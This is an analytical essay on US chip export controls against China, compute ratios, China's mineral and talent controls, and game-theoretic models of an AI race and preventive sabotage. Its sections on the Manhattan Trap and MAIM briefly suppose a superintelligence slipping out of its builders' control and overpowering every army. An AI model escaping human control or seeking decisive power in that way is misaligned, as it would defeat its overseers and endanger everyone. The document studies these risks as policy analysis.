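Premise 4 of the argument for blocking was that a leader's advantage lets it prevent others from building AI. The best evidence for this is China's small output of chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's output of AI compute in 2026 below the 4 per cent of Nvidia's that Anthropic cites, and the share could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. Miller gives 4 per cent for 2027, which implies a different trend, but all these estimates put Huawei far behind. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an IFP estimate that Huawei will make only 1 to 2 per cent as much advanced AI compute as the United States in 2026. He adds that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have said publicly that a lack of advanced chips is their main constraint.

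These figures measure what Huawei can make, which is much less than what Chinese companies can use. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about an eighth of the world's compute. If so, the United States has at most seven times as much as China in total, and the 16-to-1 ratio must measure something narrower, such as compute used to train models.

Much of China's AI compute comes from American chips. According to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*, IFP estimates that rented chips abroad supply 24 per cent of China's AI compute and smuggled chips another 22 per cent. Legal imports add to that. The narrow gap between American and Chinese models is therefore weak evidence that denying China compute would fail, because the United States has not yet denied it. 80,000 Hours similarly argues that China could not keep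 up without American help.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million chips, measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents, were smuggled into China through 2025. The middle estimate is 660,000, about a third of all the compute China had. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000, so the low end has good support, but higher figures depend on inferences about undetected smuggling. Trade records give some independent evidence, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Kondi's *Covert Compute* (2026) traces restricted Nvidia chips to China through university purchases, shipments via Southeast Asia, and an importer that handled $4.6 billion worth of chips.

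Enforcement has been thin. Mint reports that only eight American export control officers worked abroad last year, and one of them covered all of Southeast Asia. In December 2025 an officer visited a warehouse in the region to check on a company's Nvidia-powered servers. According to an indictment, the company had sent at least $510 million worth of servers to China, and it showed the officer dummy servers with stickers peeled from the real ones. The number of officers should reach 20 by the end of 2026, and could reach 65 a year later if Congress funds them.

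Chips that report their location would make such tricks harder. Nvidia has built software that can indicate which country a chip is in, and customers can choose to use it. But Reuters reports that the company opposes the Chip Security Act, a bill that would make location checks compulsory.

The November rule closes the largest legal route and already seems to be having some effect. Mint reports that one day after the rule came into force, the Malaysian arm of Damac, a data centre company that supplies Alibaba, gave up a deposit to cancel a $49 million land purchase. Much of the freed capacity may go to American companies, which would widen the US lead. Some small operators might smuggle their chips into China instead.

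Even a perfectly enforced rule would leave China with more compute next year than it has now. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* cites an IFP forecast, made before the rule, that China's compute would grow from the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s in 2026 to 8.8 million in 2027, of which 2.8 million would be rented abroad. If China lost all the rented compute and replaced none of it, it would still have 6 million, about 30 per cent more than in 2026.

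According to BOFIT, the controls have also forced Chinese companies to focus on other parts of AI development. In testimony to the House Select Committee on China, Chan says Chinese companies and officials put more emphasis on efficient models, on getting AI into wide use and on robots and other machines. He attributes this partly to the shortage of compute and partly to Beijing's own priorities. Efficient methods help China, but American companies can adopt them too and have more chips to run them on.

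Graylin's objection, that the controls push China to make its own chips, is stronger. Huawei said this autumn that its Ascend 960DT, a chip for training AI, would be ready in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. But Beijing already wanted to be self-sufficient in chips before 2022, so the controls aren't the only cause. A better design also does little about the shortage of memory, which Epoch AI considers the main obstacle to higher output. The controls on chips encourage China's chip industry, but the controls on equipment and memory slow it, so together they are less likely to backfire than a ban on finished chips alone, at least for several years.

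### Delay and prevention

A simple model shows how compute turns into a lead. Let *R* be the leader's compute divided by the follower's. Suppose that effective compute, which counts better methods as well as more chips, doubles every *T* months for both countries. The follower then needs log₂*R* doublings to reach the point where the leader is today, so

lead = *T* × log₂*R*.

IFP's figures of 16 to 1 and 13 months imply a *T* of 3.25 months, since 16 is four doublings. The table uses the same *T* for other ratios, and its last column assumes distillation always recovers half the lead.

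| American advantage in compute | Lead without distillation | Lead with distillation |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 1 | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| 16 to 1 | 13.0 months | 6.5 months |
| 32 to 1 | 16.3 months | 8.1 months |
| 64 to 1 | 19.5 months | 9.8 months |

Halving China's compute would add only about three months to the US lead, or less than two if distillation continues. Stopping distillation would add more than six months at the present compute ratio. Cutting off the 24 per cent of its compute that China rents would raise that ratio from 16 to about 21, adding around 1.3 months without distillation and 0.6 with it. By this measure, the November rule is a modest step, and the anti-distillation measures could matter far more, though they have much less legal backing.

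Even without distillation, the United States would need about 170 times China's computing power to get the 24-month lead at the top of Anthropic's range. An advantage close to that is conceivable if China had to depend on Huawei alone and Huawei's output fell to 1 per cent of Nvidia's. At 100 to 1, the model gives a lead of nearly 22 months. But the United States would have to stop nearly all chip smuggling, chip rental and legal chip sales to China, and other Chinese chipmakers would have to stay small.

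The model leaves out factors that could make the lead larger. Some training runs might need more chips in one place than any Chinese company could assemble. And if Anthropic is right that extra compute speeds up AI research, the ratio would grow, and so would the lead. But the lead could also be smaller, because a follower may get more out of a fixed amount of compute by already knowing which ideas worked.

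However large *R* is, the follower eventually reaches today's frontier as long as its effective compute keeps growing. Controls would prevent China from building a given system only if they stopped that growth, and Chinese compute is still growing quickly. Premise 4 is therefore false for China if "prevent" means stop for good. If it means delay, the controls on chipmaking equipment and memory probably work, but the controls on finished chips have worked much less well because so many chips got through.

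Most other countries are more exposed. A country without its own chip industry has nothing like Huawei to fall back on, and Washington can decide through licences how many advanced chips it gets. The November rule gives Washington this power over five countries that are not its enemies, and over the United Arab Emirates. The rule also affects friendly countries that design chips. Holland & Knight notes that Israeli companies cannot qualify for one of the two trusted statuses that exempt a designer's chips from extra licensing, so those without the other face immediate disruption.

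### Revenue as a competing interest

Washington has not tried as hard as it could to deny China chips, partly because it also wants to sell them. Reuters reports that between December 2025 and May 2026 the Trump administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips from Nvidia and AMD for Chinese companies. Approvals don't always lead to sales, and some of these chips may be weaker than an H100. Still, the number is larger than Epoch AI's middle estimate of what smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025.

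The US government has a direct financial stake in chip sales to China. Head Topics' *Trump administration blacklists Megaspeed and tightens Nvidia chip export rules to China* reports that the government takes 25 per cent of the revenue from H200 sales there, and accuses Trump and Lutnick of putting revenue and share prices above national security. Under the cost–benefit rule from the previous section, lost sales are part of the cost of denial, and the government bears some of that cost itself. The benefit is a few extra months of lead, whose value nobody can estimate with any confidence.

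Nvidia's interests also differ from those of the American AI companies that buy its chips. Miller explains that if a few companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic came to dominate AI, they could bargain harder over chip prices. Nvidia would rather have many customers, including Chinese ones. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, personally lobbied Trump to loosen the rules.

Some analysts also saw a security argument for selling. They thought that renting chips to Chinese companies would make them dependent on American suppliers, and that Washington could later threaten to cut them off. Miller replies that the administration did little to develop this leverage. The administration has now used that leverage by cutting off access, and once Chinese companies have found substitutes, it can't make the same threat again. If Washington had kept allowing rentals and held the threat in reserve, China would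 have had more compute in the meantime. The choice depends on whether Washington wants something from Beijing, such as a deal on AI safety, more than it wants a slightly longer lead.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, compares a future in which the United States trades chips for concessions with one in which it strictly enforces its controls, and considers a mix of the two more likely than either. Miller told Mint that even "half-hearted enforcement" of the November rule would make a big difference. But the rule allows officials to grant licences case by case, and it exempts chips that power commercial recommendation systems, such as those on shopping sites. Alibaba and ByteDance run such systems and also build advanced AI models, so officials will have to judge what each company's rented chips are really for.

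## China's reasons and means for denial

China has been the main target of American denial, but it has its own reasons to keep AI from others, and it controls some inputs that other AI builders need. So far it has used that control while behind in AI, and it might act differently if it took the lead.

### Beijing's stated position and its aims

Officially, Beijing opposes any country dominating the world, itself included. The preamble to China's constitution rejects "hegemonism", and Chinese leaders have promised since the 1970s never to seek hegemony. President Xi Jinping's main proposal on AI is a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which he said would help countries cooperate on development plans, rules and technical standards (Xi, 2025, *Jointly Forging a Sustainable and Brighter Future*). Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun wants the United Nations to have the central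 role in governing AI, according to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

Beijing describes American chip controls as an attempt to hold China down. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, Guo calls the November 2026 rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" (applying American law outside the United States). In the same article, Shanghai scholar Chen Hong calls American policy "technological containment".

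Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) concludes that other countries may come to need White House approval to train frontier models. It examines a leaked draft American rule that the government withdrew in March 2026. The draft would have required any foreign company that wanted more than 200,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips to get security guarantees from its own government and to invest in American AI. A White House official said that the draft did not reflect Trump's views. But the complaint has some basis, because the November rule does give Washington a say over chips going to countries such as Brazil and Malaysia.

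These statements are weak evidence of what Beijing wants, because a country that is behind has good reason to call for equal access, whatever it would do if it were ahead. Scholars disagree about China's aims. In *What Does China Want?* (2025), David Kang, Jackie Wong and Zenobia Chan conclude from Chinese leaders' words and actions that the country's goals are limited and that it cares most about stable rule at home. John Mearsheimer argues in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that great powers try to dominate their own regions, and he expects China to do so in Asia. Rush Doshi uses Communist Party documents in *The Long Game* (2021) to argue that China has a long-standing strategy to displace American leadership, first in Asia and then worldwide.

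Each view implies a different policy on AI. A government that mainly wanted to stay in power would keep unwelcome systems out of China, but would have little reason to stop Brazil from building its own. If it wanted to dominate Asia, it would also want to hold back Japan and India. If it wanted to lead the world, it would have to worry about any country that might catch up. China's actions so far can't show which aim it has, because a follower needs to protect its technology and weaken the leader's hold in all three cases.

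### Terrorism and political security

Beijing also has a counter-terrorism motive, but it defines terrorism broadly. Its 2015 Counter-Terrorism Law applies the term to advocacy as well as acts that use violence or intimidation for political ends. Officials have cited terrorism and extremism to justify detaining very large numbers of Uyghurs in Xinjiang.

Chinese officials also talk about "political security", which means protecting the Communist Party's rule and the socialist system. The National Security Law of 2015 makes it the most fundamental part of national security. For Beijing, a chatbot that argues for multi-party elections is therefore a security problem in itself, whereas Washington has only a weak security argument against an AI model that expresses foreign norms.

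China's AI rules reflect both motives. The 2023 measures that require "core socialist values" also ban content that promotes terrorism or extremism. In its 2024 AI safety framework, a national standards committee warned that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which also worries Hendrycks and colleagues.

However, the 2023 measures apply to services for the public in mainland China, and in practice they mainly control what Chinese citizens read. They don't stop a Chinese company from publishing weights that anyone abroad, including terrorists, can download and use.

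Beijing also has little political-security reason to stop foreigners from building AI, because it can usually block their services, as it does with ChatGPT. Foreign open-weight models are harder to keep out, since a dissident can run one privately.

### Minerals as a chokepoint

China's best means of denial is its large lead in mining and refining. It supplied 99 per cent of the world's gallium in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S*. Gallium goes into power electronics and radio equipment, and germanium into optical fibre and infrared lenses. China also dominates the refining of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets and other products.

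Beijing has tightened its controls in steps, often soon after an American measure. In December 2024, the month Washington restricted high-bandwidth memory, Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In April 2025, as a tariff dispute escalated, it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths. The seven, listed by the law firm Pillsbury, include dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets work at high temperatures.

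China took its largest step on 9 October 2025, when its Ministry of Commerce announced in *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) that foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to ship certain goods between other countries if listed Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of the goods' value. The ministry gave "national security and national interests" as its reasons.

The Chinese text, *商务部公告 2025 第 61 号* (2025), in principle rules out licences for weapons of mass destruction, terrorism and military use. A separate clause covers materials for making advanced chips, defined as logic chips at 14 nanometres or below and memory chips with at least 256 layers. According to CMS's *China tightens export controls on rare earths*, officials would decide licence applications for these materials case by case, along with those for AI that might have military uses.

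Terrorism plays a small part in these controls, as it does in the American chip rules. Mondaq's *PRC Announces New Export Controls On Rare Earth And Battery Materials* (2025) notes that the Chinese controls cover a wide range of commercial goods without reference to any security use. A ministry spokesman presented the controls partly as a response to an American rule, issued ten days earlier, that extended export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

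The clause on chips matters most for AI, because TSMC makes today's AI chips with processes much more advanced than the clause's 14-nanometre threshold. Beijing could in principle slow the supply of chips to American AI companies by refusing licences. It has never tried this, so nobody knows how well it would work. Factories that need only small amounts of a material could stockpile it, and a long cut-off would make mines and refineries elsewhere more profitable.

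Beijing paused the October rules after Trump and Xi met in South Korea. Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025) reports that Beijing first suspended six October notices and then the ban on exports to the United States. Both suspensions were due to end in November 2026, but Beijing extended each by about two months, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* and Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

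| Chinese control | Start | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium | August 2023 | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | December 2024 | On hold until 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on supplies to the US military | December 2024 | In force |
| Licences for seven rare earths | April 2025 | In force |
| Rules on foreign-made goods and advanced chips | October 2025 | On hold until 10 January 2027 |

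Licences give Beijing some power even while the bans are on hold, because officials can process applications slowly. American officials have complained that rare-earth magnets are arriving more slowly than expected, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). It also describes a tacit bargain in which China kept exporting minerals and Washington held off on new technology restrictions.

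Beijing thought Washington's November rule broke that bargain. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports that the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted. A week later, the ministry extended the suspension of the mineral ban, but for only two months, which let it keep using the threat in the next round of trade talks. Beijing seems to prefer threatening a ban to imposing one, perhaps because a ban can push customers to switch permanently to other suppliers.

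### Keeping technology, companies and researchers at home

China also restricts exports of know-how. In August 2020, while the United States was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok, China added algorithms for personalised recommendations to its list of technologies that need an export licence. In December 2023 it banned exports of technology for extracting and separating rare earths.

In 2026 China went further and reversed a completed company sale. Meta had paid about $2 billion for Manus, a start-up whose AI agent carries out multi-step tasks such as market research. Manus began in China but had moved its headquarters to Singapore. The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* reports that in March, Chinese authorities barred two of the founders from leaving the country. China's top economic planning agency then ordered the companies to undo the deal. In August,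 Manus announced it was becoming independent again, according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026).

IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal* explains that the agency claimed authority over the deal because teams in Beijing and Wuhan had developed the technology. By this reasoning, a Chinese start-up can't escape Beijing's control just by registering abroad. Beijing has also begun to require approval for American investment in major Chinese AI companies, including Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance.

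The order may have come too late to keep the technology from Meta, which had already built some of it into its own products. A person familiar with the agency's thinking told the *Financial Times* that the agency mainly wanted to deter similar deals and gain leverage before a summit with Trump. If so, the order may have succeeded even though Meta already had some of the technology.

Beijing limits travel as well. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reports that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need permission to go abroad. Officials choose whom to restrict by their importance to the country, whatever their rank. By September 2026, some of these employees' spouses and children needed permission too, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). New rules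 that month also let officials stop people who break technology-export rules from leaving, and analysts worry about how broad the new rules are, according to Pandey's *China Tightens Travel Rules, Imposes Exit Bans* (2026).

These travel limits could keep skilled staff from joining American companies and make Chinese methods less likely to leak. They may also backfire, because young engineers who expect to lose the right to travel have a reason to leave before that happens.

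### Turning away Nvidia's chips

China has also discouraged its companies from buying American chips. This makes American denial less effective in the long run, though it doesn't deny AI to anyone else.

In November 2025, Beijing told data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips in new projects. Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed. Trivium's *Doing Their Own Work Well* notes that most Chinese data centres get some state money, and that Beijing can easily make exceptions because it never published the order as a regulation.

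Two months later, just as Washington approved sales of the H200, Chinese customs officials said the chip could not enter the country. According to Asia Financial's *China Puts Strict Curbs on Purchases of Nvidia’s H200 Chips*, the government told companies not to buy it unless necessary. The companies had already ordered more than two million, at about $27,000 each. It was unclear whether Beijing wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers, get concessions from Washington or just have more time to decide. The Decoder's *Despite Trump's approval, China slows Nvidia chip imports to protect domestic industry* reports that officials considered requiring H200 buyers to also buy a certain share of Chinese chips.

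Nvidia did sell $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, to China in the third quarter of 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At $27,000 each, that would be roughly 90,000 chips, less than a twentieth of the January orders. Nvidia has since stopped shipping them to China.

The Fudan analysis gives a reason for Beijing to refuse chips that its companies badly want. It argues that a complete American cut-off could speed up the development of Chinese chips, whereas limited sales of weaker chips could keep China a follower for longer. David Sacks also defended the sales by arguing that they would discourage Chinese competitors. If both are right, H200 sales help Chinese AI companies now but take customers from Huawei.

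The policy raises electricity costs because Huawei's chips use more power than Nvidia's for the same work, and local governments have cut some data centres' power bills by up to half to compensate. But Chinese companies now have 41 per cent of the country's market for AI chips, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. Investors seem to expect American controls to help Chinese chipmakers further. The day after Washington announced its November rule, shares in SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, rose by as much as 9 per cent, while shares in the AI developer Z.ai fell by 6.8 per cent.

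### Why a follower gives AI away

China restricts AI know-how, but many of its companies give away finished models. Xi has made sharing AI part of his diplomacy. In July 2026 he offered to help developing countries with AI and told a Shanghai conference that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran (2026). He later proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for the BRICS countries, which include Brazil, India and Russia.

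Publishing free models suits a country that is behind in AI. Suppose another country values the best American model at 100 and the best alternative at 30. Washington can demand up to 70 in money or political favours before that country would do better to switch. If a Chinese company then publishes a free model worth 80, Washington can demand only 20. China loses some possible sales but not much political power, because any country it pressed too hard could turn to the better American model.

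China's incentive to publish its models would reverse if it took the lead. If it had the model worth 100 and the best alternative were worth 80, publishing it would mean giving up the 20 that Beijing could otherwise demand. Xi's offers are therefore weak evidence of what he would do with the world's best model.

A government that downloads a free Chinese model still needs chips to run it, and the United States controls access to most of the good ones. The government also learns only part of what it would need to train a frontier model itself. Free models therefore weaken American control over who can use AI much more than over who can build it.

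The United States spreads AI too, but in a form that keeps customers dependent. Since April 2026 it has invited groups of American companies to offer foreign buyers complete packages of chips, data storage, models and applications. Xi's cloud platform might also keep users dependent, because its operator could cut them off, whereas nobody can take back a downloaded model. George Chen, an analyst quoted in Business Standard's *Asia-Pacific must embrace open trade, fair growth, says Xi Jinping*, thinks China wants to look like a technology partner, in contrast to a more restrictive Washington.

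Some Chinese companies already keep their best models closed. In 2025 Alibaba published many of its Qwen models but sold its largest, Qwen3-Max, only as a service, and ByteDance also kept its main models closed. This fits the wider trend Anthropic described, though Kimi K3 is an exception.

An order to stop publishing weights, or a licence requirement for them, would be much better evidence that Beijing is practising denial than a company's closed model, because a company with paying customers can earn more by selling access. For now, Beijing lets companies give their weights away but restricts their researchers' travel. These policies may be consistent, because published weights contain what a company has already built, while its researchers know how to build the next model.

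### If China were a year ahead

Under the simple compute model in the previous section, China would need about 13 times the effective compute of the United States for its best model to be a year ahead of the best American one. The United States now has an advantage of about 16 to 1, so China would have to improve its relative position about 200-fold.

China could pull ahead by making far more and better chips, or by finding methods that get about 200 times as much out of each chip as American methods do. It could also pull ahead if American companies stopped work. If China needs six months to catch up, as Scher and colleagues guess, the stop would have to last about 18 months. If ChinaTalk is right that China would need 13 or 14 months without American models to copy, it would have to last more than two years.

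The first three premises of the argument for blocking would largely hold if China led. AI would be just as powerful, and Beijing would have as much reason to fear an American system as Washington has to fear a Chinese one. Beijing might have more reason, since it counts political ideas among its security threats.

Whether a lead would give China the means to block others (premise 4) depends on how China got ahead. If it dominated chipmaking, it could cut off American companies from chips, much as the United States tries to cut off Chinese ones. If it had only found better methods, the United States would still have most of the chips and could overtake China soon after learning those methods.

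Under the rule for when denial is worthwhile, China's gain would depend heavily on whether it dominated chipmaking or led only in methods. The following illustrative numbers keep the fall in the leader's share at 0.3, as before. If China dominated chipmaking, the United States might have a 0.5 chance of catching up, and denial might have a 0.6 chance of preventing that. The gain would be 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.09, the same as in the American example. If China led only in methods, the United States might have a 0.9 chance of catching up, and mineral controls might have only a 0.1 chance of preventing it. The gain would then be 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.027.

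The cost could also be higher for Beijing because China's growth depends heavily on exports. *Business Standard* expects China's trade surplus to exceed $1 trillion in 2026. If American retaliation raised the cost to 0.05, cutting off minerals would not be worthwhile if China led only in methods, but cutting off chips would be worthwhile if China dominated them.

Secrecy would protect a lead in methods better than trade restrictions would. Beijing could tell companies to stop publishing model weights and keep more researchers in China, which would cost much less than a trade war. The Party's control over business would help, because officials can undo even a completed sale, as the Manus case shows. Washington's order on Anthropic's models, by contrast, relied on export law and lasted less than three weeks.

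If China led in AI, it would have less reason to block most other countries. A country that is years behind poses little threat to China's lead and could be a good customer. If such a country tried to catch up using American chips, China would need the United States' help to stop it.

### Evidence from industries that China leads

China already leads the world in some industries, and its behaviour in them is better evidence than its speeches of how it would use a lead in AI. It sells batteries and magnets all over the world, but in October 2025 it announced restrictions on exporting the equipment and technology used to make lithium batteries and to process the rare earths that go into magnets. It has since put those restrictions on hold. If China led in AI, it might likewise sell access to its best models without releasing their weights or the methods used to build them, as the leading American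 companies mostly do now.

According to Mondaq, the legal terms of the October controls resemble American ones. Both countries claim authority over goods made abroad with their materials or technology. Guo's complaint about "long-arm jurisdiction" would apply to his own government's rules if they came back into force.

Beijing introduced all these controls during a trade and technology conflict with Washington, and several followed a specific American measure within days or weeks. They therefore show that China will withhold technology in a dispute, but not that it would do so just to stay ahead.

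The two countries' power to block others also comes from different sources. Washington depends on foreign chip companies, so it needs their governments' continued cooperation. Beijing controls its mines and refineries directly and can act alone, but it has no similar group of allies to call on when it needs technology it doesn't control.

The United States and China are most alike in how they would treat each other. How China would treat other countries depends more on which scholars are right about its aims. If Kang, Wong and Chan are right, a China that led in AI would guard its own technology and leave most other countries alone. If Doshi is right, it would have a reason to keep a large country such as India dependent on Chinese AI, and India could not count on China continuing to release free models.

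## Rivalry between the two: racing, sabotage and preventive attack

China could do far more than Brazil to punish Washington for cutting off its supply of AI chips. It can withhold minerals, spend more on its own chips, or attack American data centres before the United States finishes a system that Beijing fears. Washington has similar options against China. A government that tries to hold back an equal therefore has to consider how its rival will respond, because the response may leave both countries less safe.

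### How a race trades safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of an AI race. Each of *n* teams has a random capability *c* between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. This AI works as intended with probability equal to the winning team's *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster.

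A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 it does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks. When µ is small, even a less skilled team can win by taking more risks.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. The follower can overtake only by reducing its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety. It would then get about *s* − Δ, whereas letting the leader win would give it *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking isn't worthwhile as long as *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses

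*s* = Δ/*e*,

or complete safety if Δ is larger than *e*. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the winner's AI has a 70 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Halving the enmity reduces that to 40 per cent.

Under this formula, denial could reduce the leader's safety. Holding a rival back increases Δ, but it may also make the rival more hostile and so increase *e*. If export controls raised the American lead from 0.2 to 0.3 and enmity from 0.5 to 0.9, the leader's safety would fall from 0.40 to 0.33. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows how to measure enmity on this scale.

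Knowledge of capabilities also matters. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to a race between two teams.

| Importance of skill (µ) | Enmity (*e*) | Risk if teams know no capabilities | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does one that knows a rival is close behind. The risk usually grows with the number of teams. With µ and *e* both at 1 and all capabilities known, it rises from 67 per cent with two teams to 83 per cent with five. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) mentions a related finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting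 an industry among more developers shifts its resources towards speed.

In this highly simplified model, each team chooses its safety level once and can't change it when a rival speeds up. There is only one prize, and nobody can steal from or attack anyone else.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI developers who can watch each other and change speed at any time. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies but think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, slower than the fastest possible AI development (speed 1). Whenever the best AI is ahead of safety research, both developers risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

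If the two start level with each other and with safety research, both would rather keep pace with safety than race for ever when the effective rate of disaster is at least

(1 − *g*)(α − β).

Here α is the rate at which a developer's own progress raises its profits, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If *g* is 0.5 and α − β is 0.2, the threshold is 0.1. But two developers may still race even when both would rather slow down. Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is stable at low risk and only pacing is stable at high risk. At intermediate risk, either can be stable, depending on what each developer expects the other to do.

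The game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has the same pattern. If players must choose between always being safe and always being unsafe, unsafe play is the only stable outcome when the maximum risk of disaster is below about 52 per cent, and safe play is the only stable outcome when it is above about 92 per cent. These thresholds depend on the game's payoffs, so they don't carry over to real AI, but they illustrate that a race can continue even when the danger is large.

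The two models give opposite results on secrecy. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a developer that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. In the older model, teams can't respond to each other, so they can use knowledge only to judge when a gamble is worth taking. Washington and Beijing can respond to each other, so the newer model is the better guide on this point.

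### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence would be as decisive as advocates of a race assume, racing to build it is self-defeating.

The most immediate danger is that a rival strikes first, by attacking data centres and chip factories. If the United States avoided such an attack, it might still lose control of the finished system, which is assumed to be able to defeat every army in the world, including America's. That assumption also makes losing control more likely, because a decisive advantage requires progress too rapid for other countries to keep up, which leaves the least time to work out how to control the system. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would have the same decisive advantage over other Americans that the United States had over China.

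Katzke and Futerman see only three ways a race could avoid a serious risk of war. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing and the United States would have no reason to hurry. Washington might keep its project secret, but this would be very hard because the data centres are so large. Or China might hold back from attacking because it expected to win, but the race would then be so close that neither side had time to spare for safety. Better security would stop China from erasing the American lead by stealing the work, but it would also give China a stronger reason to attack.

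They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. They illustrate this with payoffs of 10 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let *t* be the probability that the other country holds back. Holding back is worth 10*t* on average, and racing is worth 2*t* + (1 − *t*), so a country should hold back if *t* is more than one in nine. With these payoffs, even a weak inspection system could give each country enough trust to hold back.

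The result depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If a country that raced alone could expect 9, it would hold back only if it were at least 50 per cent confident that the other would too. If it could expect more than 10, it would race whatever the other did, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who thought the United States could control superintelligence and remain a democracy might well put the figure above 10. Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which fear of the other side is enough to justify racing. Washington would go ahead if it thought its own project had a 10 per cent chance of ending in disaster, but that holding back meant a 20 per cent chance of a Chinese superintelligence that was equally bad for the United States.

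Katzke and Futerman's argument is most persuasive to people who accept that winning would be nearly as dangerous as losing. It also applies only to a race to superintelligence. They say that in 2024 most American policymakers wanted a general lead in technology, which does not require such a race.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues also expect a race for superintelligence to invite attack, but they think the threat of attack could keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers don't attack each other because each could still destroy the other in return. Under MAIM, a state would act earlier, by sabotaging a rival's AI project before it was finished. The argument has four steps:

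1. A bid for dominance through superintelligence threatens the survival of rival states.
2. The rivals can see the bid coming.
3. They can sabotage it.
4. The threat of sabotage therefore deters the bid.

Sabotage could start with covert interference and escalate to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres and finally to wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that a state facing the milder measures would back down before its rival used the harsher ones.

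Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the rest. They estimate that China is only about six months behind the United States, think it could probably steal a finished model, and expect nuclear powers to find ways to protect their weapons. In their reply, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue, as Aschenbrenner does, that a few months could be decisive once AI systems did all AI research, a stage they call an intelligence recursion. They add that even allies would have reason to worry, because the builder might lose control of the superintelligence.

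This is a good reply to the point about six months, but it makes the threat conditional. A bid endangers Beijing's survival only if a recursion works and moves quickly, so Beijing would have to risk a war based on a forecast. Wildeford and Delaney suspect that leaders would not be confident enough to do that. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies already routinely spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks. But preparing an attack carries little risk, and a president may never use the plan.

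### Whether rivals could see a bid coming

A government can count a rival's chips and photograph its data centres, but chips and data centres are only a rough guide to how capable the rival's AI is. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek's R1, which surprised senior American officials in January 2025. DeepSeek credited much of its success to better algorithms, which don't show up in satellite pictures. Spies would also have to follow many laboratories at once, and a breakthrough could come faster than they could report it.

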